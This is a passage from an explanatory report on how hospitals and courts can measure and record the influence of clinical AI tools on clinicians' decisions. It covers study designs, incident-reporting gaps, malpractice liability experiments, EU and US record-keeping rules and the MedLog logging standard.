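A hospital can measure the system's average influence more directly by randomizing whether clinicians see its output. The software still runs every time, so researchers can identify the cases where a mark or alert would have appeared. The estimated effect is the outcome rate when the output is shown minus the rate when it is hidden.

Suppose a hospital hides the AI's marks on 1,000 of 20,000 radiographs, chosen at random. A panel later finds that radiologists missed something important on 10% of those images and on 7% of the others. The marks therefore reduced the miss rate by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5.

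This design measures the software's immediate effect on radiologists who are used to having it. It may overstate the benefit if they have become less watchful when working without it, as the Polish endoscopists may have. Assigning each clinician to work either with or without the software for several months would capture more of the change in habits, although the two groups could still learn from each other, as may have happened in Nairobi.

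Randomised trials of alerts that warn of deterioration are rare. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, cite a review that found only one trial randomising individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues suggest that cost, technical difficulties and ethical concerns discourage hospitals from running such trials.

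The ethical objection is that some patients go without help. It is strongest once there is good evidence that the software works, and weaker when the hospital does not yet know. Withholding could even benefit some patients, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a strategy that reduces automation bias by holding back selected recommendations. (That strategy chooses what to withhold, so it doesn't provide the random comparison needed to measure influence.)

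### Running the model silently

A hospital can also run a model on current patients before launch and store the results without showing them to clinicians. It can then measure how accurate the model is before any response to its alerts can change patients' outcomes. It can also see what clinicians do unaided for the patients the model would flag.

Stanford Hospital tested the Epic Deterioration Index before introducing alerts. The model uses 31 measurements from the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 6,232 hospital stays between January and May 2020. In 152 of them, the patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care or needed the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse.

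The hospital chose an alert threshold of 65. At that threshold, about one flagged patient in five had such an emergency 6 to 18 hours later, but the model caught only about one emergency in five. The vendor's figures also counted emergencies less than six hours away, which would have left staff too little time to respond.

Silent running before launch provides examples of D(0), the decision without the output, but only for earlier patients. Comparing them with patients treated after launch can make a change in staffing or patient mix look like an effect of the software. The Nairobi trial avoided this problem by doing its silent runs at the same time as the alerts.

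### Comparing patients around an alert threshold

When an alert appears only above a fixed score, patients just below and just above the threshold should be similar except that only those above it trigger the alert. Comparing them is called regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain the usual calculation, which fits a separate straight line on each side of the threshold, using only patients near it. With Stanford's threshold of 65, the lines are:

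Below: outcome = a₀ + b₀ × (score − 65)

Above: outcome = a₁ + b₁ × (score − 65)

The estimated effect of the alert is a₁ − a₀, the gap between the two lines at a score of 65.

Gallo and colleagues applied this method to 9,938 patients in four Stanford units during 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and doctor received an alert to meet, work through a checklist and consider preventive action. The outcome was whether the patient then needed the rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiopulmonary arrest.

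The main analysis used 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold of 65. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in these emergencies (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Among patients whose scores had been calculated silently, the same comparison found no significant difference at the threshold (an estimated increase of 2.7 points, −3.7 to 9.1). This makes it less likely that something else about patients near the threshold explains the result.

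The evidence is fairly weak. The confidence interval ranged from almost no benefit to a very large one, and it included zero when the researchers used patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The study found no clear effect on deaths in hospital, which fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6). The result covers the alert, meeting and checklist together, and applies only to patients with scores near 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for patients with much higher scores, because staff can already see these patients getting worse.

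Crossing the alert threshold does not always lead to a team meeting. If crossing it reduces emergencies by 4 percentage points and raises the share of patients whose team meets from 10% to 50%, the estimated effect of a meeting is a reduction of 4 / 0.4 = 10 percentage points. This estimate applies to patients whose teams met because of the alert, and it assumes that the alert helped only by prompting the meeting.

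### When the threshold comparison fails

The comparison cannot measure the software's full influence if clinicians also see scores below the threshold. A doctor might respond to a visible 64 almost as strongly as to a 66. Suppose that 30% of patients with scores near 65 would have an emergency without the software. Seeing the score leads doctors to act earlier, which reduces this to 22%, and the alert reduces it to 20% for patients above the threshold. The comparison would show an effect of 2 percentage points, although the software had prevented emergencies in 10% of the patients with alerts.

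Stanford avoided this by showing staff only which patients were at high risk. Holdsworth and colleagues report that clinicians generally preferred this approach, and that the model was not accurate enough for differences between individual scores to be meaningful.

When clinicians can see the number on both sides of the threshold, the method can still measure the effect of a label. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* used it to isolate the effect of marking a blood test result as abnormal. Similarly, a comparison at the boundary between green and orange in the New York COVID-19 score would measure only the effect of the colour.

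Frequent recalculation causes another problem. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, but an alert can change the scores that follow it. Suppose a patient reaches 66 and would have reached 80 untreated, but the alert leads to early treatment and the score rises no further. The analysis places this patient just above the threshold, among patients who would never have become so ill. Patients like this make the group just above the threshold sicker than the group just below, so the alert looks less effective than it was.

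Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out how large the distortion can be. In one mathematical example, an alert that reduces risk by 4 percentage points appears to increase it by 1. Using each patient's first score helps, provided that early and late alerts work equally well, but restricting the analysis to patients closer to the threshold does not.

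Gallo and colleagues recognised the problem and found no sign of scores bunching near the threshold. They expected any bias to make the alert look less effective. Hait shows that bias can also make it look more effective, and that an even spread of scores does not rule out bias, because an alert might lower some patients' later scores while closer monitoring raises others'. Hait does not estimate whether this affected the Stanford result or any other published study.

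Researchers must also know which threshold and model version applied to each patient. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, 2025) proposes a method for hospitals that change both over time. The method compares patients using the scores they would have received if they had arrived in a different order. So far the evidence for it comes from simulations.

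### What reports of real incidents lack

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA's MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 73% did not show whether the person reporting it was a health professional (compared with 43%). Without a date and place, an investigator would struggle to find the matching entry in an inference log.

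The reports can also mislead readers about the cause. In January 2019, a heart test called HeartFlow gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The database lists this as an injury, but the company's investigation found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues suggest having independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, which would avoid relying on a manufacturer's account of its own product.

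Reports centred on malfunctions are poorly suited to recording AI influence. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the model may still be working correctly. In the invented case, the software correctly marked the nodule and was not designed to find a collapsed lung, so the case might never reach the database.

TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, gained a machine learning feature in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system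 allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

The increase is worrying, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries. To calculate p1 and p0, an investigator would need the number of operations with and without the AI feature, since a device that surgeons use more often will produce more reports even if it is equally safe. For a single operation, they would need to know where the system showed the instrument, where the instrument was and whether the surgeon relied on the display. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the device or its AI to the alleged injuries. A lack of such evidence would not show that the device is safe either, because the reports are not designed to establish causes.

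Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that such reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data transfer, workflow or user. In one analysis they cite, 16% of 266 reports on machine learning devices described actual harm and 4% described near misses. They also cite a finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates, so a product's name often doesn't identify the version involved. The problem codes are little help, since *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 broad categories, one of which covers both AI and conventional software.

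Some incidents are missing from the database altogether. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, reports research that found at least 12,000 adverse events across medical devices went uncounted after the FDA allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

Safety organisations have only recently turned to AI. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened its incident-reporting network to AI errors (Mariah Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has begun investigating ambient voice technology, which drafts notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. Its interim chief executive has said that the safety implications are not fully understood (quoted in Carey Taylor, *Our response to the National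 Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026). The investigation was still under way in September 2026.

Reviewers can better estimate the AI's influence when they have both its advice and the clinician's notes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics, which found that a language model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits. In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. Some of those clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice, so reviewers would also need the notes from before they saw it to tell whether the advice changed the plan or merely agreed with it.

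## Who is held responsible, and what the law requires to be kept

Courts usually decide whether a clinician was negligent by comparing their care with what competent colleagues would have done. A patient can win such a claim without proving that AI influenced the clinician, but will usually need that proof to hold the software's developer liable. Record-keeping laws in Europe and the United States mostly cover what a system did and who opened a record, so they preserve little evidence of that influence.

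### What a patient has to prove

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused an injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American and German courts both follow this scheme but differ in who decides. In the United States, a lay jury weighs the testimony of experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court usually appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles whether the care was adequate.

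English courts apply the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the test still applies when a doctor uses AI. JMW's *AI in the NHS*, which takes the patient's side, argues that the legal question is whether the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, not whether the tool was wrong.

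With AI, proving causation can require showing both that the output led the clinician into error and that the error injured the patient. If the woman in the invented case sued the radiologist who missed her collapsed lung, she would have to show that a competent radiologist would have reported it and that earlier treatment would have spared her some harm. She would not need to show that the box round the nodule contributed to the miss. The box's influence would matter if she sued the developer, or if the radiologist or hospital tried to pass on some of the blame.

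### How missing evidence affects each defendant

The radiologist might argue that many careful colleagues would have missed the collapse with that box on the screen. A panel of other radiologists could support this argument, but only the radiologist signed the report.

Hospitals are less able to blame the software. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. This legal statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

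Mishcon de Reya explains that, in the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a hospital cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely. A hospital is therefore likely to be liable if AI causes harm that it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the software to be used. Hospitals can also be liable for their employees' negligent use of AI. A patient suing an NHS trust may therefore not have to distinguish the doctor's error from the software's, but the trust would have to distinguish them if it wanted the developer to pay part of the damages.

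A hospital can also be at fault for how it organises work. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that reduces its doctors to checking AI output, then gives them more patients because checking is quicker. Most of these doctors would probably accept whatever the AI suggested. If one of them missed a diagnosis, the patient could use staffing plans and average checking times as evidence against the clinic, without proving what influenced that doctor.

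A claim against the developer depends much more on evidence of influence. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes one of the UKJT's examples, in which a developer may owe a duty to patients whose scans its software misreads. The duty could arise if the developer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Experiments on automation bias could help prove what the developer should have known. The patient would still have to show that the error misled the radiologist, and the limits on the probability of causation described earlier often leave that uncertain.

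Courts do not always require proof of what a doctor would have done. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which the UKJT cites, a breast implant ruptured after the manufacturer had failed to warn doctors adequately of the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a proper warning. The decision does not bind English courts, and it concerned a missing warning rather than a wrong output. But a patient could use it to argue that a developer should not escape liability just because nobody can say what a doctor would have done.

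English law also has a more lenient test for some harms with several causes. According to Mishcon de Reya, when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, a patient may need to show only that a party's breach "materially contributed to the damage". The UKJT sees no reason in principle why the test could not apply to AI. The test would not help much in the invented case, because the patient would still need evidence that the box contributed to the miss and that the developer had breached a duty by drawing a correct box.

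A court may draw an adverse inference against a party that loses or withholds evidence it should have kept. A hospital that deleted an inference log after receiving a complaint could therefore harm its defence. But a court is unlikely to fault a hospital for having no record of where the radiologist looked, because hospitals do not normally collect that evidence.

Records also matter when a clinician did not use AI. The UKJT warns that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. A log showing that the software was unavailable that day would help a doctor accused of this.

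### What mock jurors decided

Courts have set few precedents on AI and radiologists' liability. Lawsuits over new imaging technology have tended to come years after its introduction, although the delay has shortened. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

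There are few real cases, so researchers have tested hypothetical ones on members of the public. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 in which 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. In each case the patient or the patient's family was suing the radiologist. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

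| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when the AI had found the abnormality they missed. Support for the patient was then higher than in the version without AI, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 points for the lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, support did not clearly differ from the version without AI.

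Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning it makes mistakes gives them more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. This explanation fits the 50% error rate better than the 1% rate. At 1%, participants may have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. In the lung cancer case, error rates lowered support for the patient by only 6 to 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, drops of that size could easily be due to chance.

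A radiologist using this defence in court would need to know how often the AI's marks are wrong on similar patients. Hospitals that save only the marks radiologists accept would not have the data to calculate this.

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Brian Sheppard, Michael Bruno and colleagues tested whether the order of reading matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI result and missed the bleed both times.

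Of the 142 participants who were told of a single reading, 106 (75%) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. Of the 140 who were told of two readings, 74 (53%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The rate with two readings was close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, though the two experiments had different participants.

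The experiment did not examine why the second reading helped. The radiologist who read twice had formed an opinion before seeing the AI result and had also looked at the scan again, so participants may have rewarded independence, effort or both. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag visible each time could separate the two explanations. Participants learned about the first reading from the story, but a radiologist in court would need a record of it.

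### What hypothetical cases cannot show

Participants in these experiments had much less information than a real jury, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* points out about the *NEJM AI* experiment. In a trial, jurors would hear experts argue about whether the miss was reasonable and would discuss the case together before reaching a verdict.

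Jurors might also see the scan, which could hurt the radiologist's case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI box on a saved image would point out the abnormality very clearly. But an expert witness could show the jury similar boxes that turned out to mark nothing abnormal, which might persuade jurors more than an error rate would.

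Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of public view, and that those that go to court can take years, so the researchers used hypothetical cases. The results may still affect settlements, because a hospital that expects to lose before a jury has more reason to settle.

The cases also covered only missed abnormalities, so they do not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false AI mark and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Participants judged the radiologist's care, so the results do not show whether jurors could recognise that AI had influenced a decision, or how they would divide the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

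### How people judge treatment advice

A doctor who rejects AI advice about treatment must choose a different treatment, so people may be judging that treatment as well as the doctor's disagreement with the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

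Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received helps to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment.

| Group | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
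| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

American adults rated either dose 0.42 points higher when the AI supported it, although the treatment and the harm were the same. The AI's support made a statistically significant difference only for the nonstandard dose among German doctors, and only for the standard dose among German adults. The American results matched those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had tested the same scenario on 2,000 adults.

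When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI for personalised treatment. The evidence from German doctors is limited because the equivalence test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points, which is as large as the drop in these doctors' ratings when standard advice was rejected. These doctors also worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts in Germany.

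The researchers told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Like the radiology experiments, this one therefore tested opinions about the standard of care but not about causation, which is the hardest question about AI influence.

### The argument over who should pay

Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports healthcare professionals, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages when AI contributes to harm. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its argument that clinicians may face a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice from a system they have little control over and may barely understand.

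The radiology experiments support only part of this argument. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who rejected a correct AI result, but no harsher than usual on those who made the same mistake as the AI. According to Penn State, Baird says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement will count against them if they are wrong. The cost of unnecessary tests then falls on patients and everyone who pays for healthcare. Fear of being sued could therefore lead clinicians to defer to AI, as automation bias does.

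Keeping AI results may strengthen that incentive. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on images in the PACS. A radiologist there knows that any AI finding they dismiss could later appear in court.

Medical Protection wants the law changed. In England and Wales, product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence, but courts have not treated standalone software as a product. Phillips adds that the position is not entirely settled and the Law Commission plans a review. She also defends negligence law as flexible because a court can examine everyone involved, including a hospital that adopted software carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated how well it worked. JMW object that reform designed to protect doctors could excuse negligent care and weaken accountability to patients.

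The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, also wants to spread liability more widely. It published a framework for dividing responsibility in late October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the association's view, doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of how the software is built and used is outside their control.

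In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a product to be held responsible if the product causes harmful errors. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

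It should be fairly easy to establish from a hospital's policies whether the AI was mandatory, but it could be much harder to establish whether a physician used it as intended. If a product's instructions call for radiologists to read the image before switching on the marks, a court would need to know when the marks appeared and what the radiologist had concluded by then. Without a record, the legal protection could depend on the physician's own account.

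Hospitals generally favour making developers responsible for monitoring their systems, because outsiders may struggle to spot flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring that would add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can also argue that the clinician makes the final decision. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a heart screening tool avoided liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors.

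The argument for holding the licensed doctor responsible is strongest when the doctor had the time and information to judge the software's output independently. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that human oversight could otherwise become a way of finding someone to blame. A licence can establish who was supposed to make the decision, but it is poor evidence of how much the software influenced them.

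Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that the public consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a perception that the human operator is in control.

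### What must be recorded, and from when

None of the main European and American rules requires a complete record of how AI influenced a clinician.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies | Does it cover what clinicians saw or did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | 2 August 2028 for medical devices, 2 December 2027 for emergency triage systems | Not explicitly |
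| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that allows people to oversee the system | Same dates | No record required |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Disclosure of relevant evidence in court | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Only if a record already exists |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Ways to record activity in systems that hold patient data | In force | Use of the system, but nothing specific to AI |
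| US certification rule for health record software | Ability to collect users' feedback on some decision support | From 1 January 2025 | Yes, but not for predictive AI |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No usage records | Current version from January 2026 | No |

Most AI medical devices that need an independent safety assessment count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

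Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor how the system performs in use. The article does not list the events that medical AI must log. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. A developer of medical software could probably comply by logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors, without recording whether a result appeared on a clinician's screen.

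Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisations that use the systems. Other laws may set a different period. Article 26 also requires these organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the AI. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that those people can interpret its output correctly and disregard or override it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a hospital to record whether a clinician looked at an output or why they accepted it.

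### Disclosure in European product claims

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, so a patient can claim against the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. Under Article 9, if a patient with a plausible claim requests it, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

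Article 10 also helps patients prove causation. The court must presume that a defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. It can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Courts have yet to settle whether patients can use these presumptions to link a faulty output to a doctor's decision. If a defect and a doctor's mistake both caused the damage, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

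The presumptions would be little help to the woman in the invented case. The software found the nodule it was designed to find, so she would have to argue that something else was defective, such as a display that made users think the software had checked the whole image.

The AI Liability Directive, a proposal the EU has since dropped, would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to a harmful AI output. Its explanatory text excluded cases where AI only gave advice that a person took into account, on the grounds that the damage could then be traced to a human act or omission. That reasoning leaves out how hard it is to show what part the advice played in the person's decision.

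Logs may no longer exist by the time a patient needs them. Under the Product Liability Directive, patients normally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that kept its AI logs for only the six-month minimum could delete them long before that period ends. If nobody else has a copy, the patient cannot obtain them under Article 9.

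### American rules on audit logs and decision support

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. Its purpose is to protect the data, and it does not specify what each log entry must include. A hospital could comply with a log that shows a doctor opened a patient's chart but not whether an AI score was on the page. Hospitals must keep documentation required by the rule for six years, but the rule does not clearly state that this includes every raw audit log.

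The federal certification rule for health record software comes closest to requiring a record of use. As adopted in 2024, it requires certified software to let users give feedback on decision support that is based on established clinical evidence. The software must also be able to export the recommendation, the action taken, any feedback, and the user, date and location. This would connect a recommendation to what the clinician did next, but the requirement does not cover predictive models, and it does not require hospitals to collect the data.

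For predictive models, the same rule mainly requires descriptions of the model, such as its purpose, training data and known limitations. The government proposed removing this requirement in December 2025. The descriptions could help a doctor decide how far to trust a score, but they contain nothing about individual patients.

Under its guidance on decision support, the FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Software that gives doctors recommendations based on other patient information may be exempt from regulation as a device if it lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The guidance does not require anyone to record whether doctors carry out that review.

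## Ways to record influence, and what they cost

Hospitals could learn more about AI's influence by logging every time the AI runs, saving what appeared on the screen, recording the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's output, or recording where clinicians look and the reasons for their decisions. Recording an opinion first comes closest to showing what the clinician would have decided without the AI, but it changes how clinicians work and suits only some tasks. Records that reveal more about clinicians are also easier to use against them.

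### A standard log of every AI run

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard first posted in October 2025. It adapts the idea of syslog, a standard format computers use to record events. Each time an AI model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields.

| Field | What it contains | Use in studying influence |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number and technical details | Helps put events in order |
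| Model | Name and version | None directly |
| User | The software process that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | May identify the recipient |
| Target | Usually the patient | Links the run to a chart |
| Inputs | The data the model received | None directly |
| Internal artifacts | Intermediate steps and confidence estimates | None directly |
| Outputs | Results meant for clinicians or patients | What the clinician may have seen |
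| Outcomes | Clinical actions, patients' results and sometimes EHR activity after the output | What happened next |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | The clinician's own account |

The user field may name a scheduled job instead of a doctor. Noori and colleagues note that linking a run to one clinician is harder on a hospital ward, where a team cares for each patient, than in an outpatient clinic.

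The software builds each record from a series of messages. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, the first message, at 09:02:11, would create an identification number and contain the header, model, user, patient and a pointer to the radiograph. A second message with the same number would add the box at 09:02:49. Later messages could add the signed report and, the next day, the discovery of the collapsed lung. The first message goes out before the model has finished, so a record exists even if the run fails.

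Clinics with limited equipment could start by recording only the header, model and outputs. That would help them monitor the software, but it would leave out the outcomes and feedback, which are the best evidence of influence.

### What the MedLog pilots found

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places.

| Pilot | What the AI did | Patients | Records | Evidence about influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
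| Bern, 114 days | Warned of failing circulation or breathing | 212 | 223,840 | Blood tests after alarms |
| Ho Chi Minh City, 289 days | Warned of worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 | A clinician's responses to alerts |
| San Diego, 89 days | Filled in reports on the quality of sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | None, as it did not advise on care |
| New York, 244 days | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Calls to patients, which staff may have made for other reasons |

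Noori and colleagues used the Bern log to find the cluster of alarms around admission and to examine whether alarms changed what clinicians did. For each alarm that followed at least eight hours without one, they measured the time to the next test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation fails. They compared this with the time to the next test after randomly chosen moments without an alarm, taken from the same patient within 72 hours of the alarm.

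Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of the other moments. Adjusted for the time since the previous test, the testing rate was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

Noori and colleagues caution that this does not show the alarms caused the extra tests. A patient who was getting worse could have set off the alarm and independently worried the doctor. Comparing different moments in the same patient's care controls for differences between patients, but not for changes in that patient's condition over time.

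The pilot was part of a randomised trial in which parts of the intensive care unit alternate between periods with and without alerts, but the log analysis covered only patients in the group with alerts. If the hospital also ran BEACON silently in the periods without alerts, researchers could check how often doctors ordered tests after alarms that nobody saw.

Extra testing could also make the alarms look more accurate. BEACON's definition of circulatory failure includes a high lactate level, so doctors who test more patients after alarms may confirm more failures. The treatment effect described earlier has the opposite result, because successful care makes a correct warning look false.

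The Vietnamese pilot stored a record only when the model issued an alert, so researchers could not use its log to study whether clinicians took the absence of an alert as reassurance. The Bern log avoided this gap by including every prediction.

### The cost of logging every run

BEACON recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, which produced more than 1,000 records per patient. Systems that work in many steps can generate far more detail. In Decision2Care, the diagnostic system that Bao and colleagues describe, the model answers an average of 233 questions per case.

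The Bern team saved space by storing pointers to data the hospital already held. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping detailed records for a shorter time than summaries, or recording full detail only for a random sample of runs or for runs that look risky. But a log of only risky runs would miss the ordinary cases in which automation bias might develop slowly, so a hospital studying influence would need the random sample too.

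Logging need not slow clinicians down noticeably, because the software can send log messages in the background without delaying alerts.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the records can contain patients' details and traces of clinicians' behaviour. Noori and colleagues recommend the same protections as for the EHR, including limited access and pseudonyms. Vendors worry that someone with a large collection of inputs and outputs could imitate a model or work out which patients' data its developers had used. The proposed response combines technical safeguards with agreements that forbid reverse engineering.

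### Saving what was on the screen

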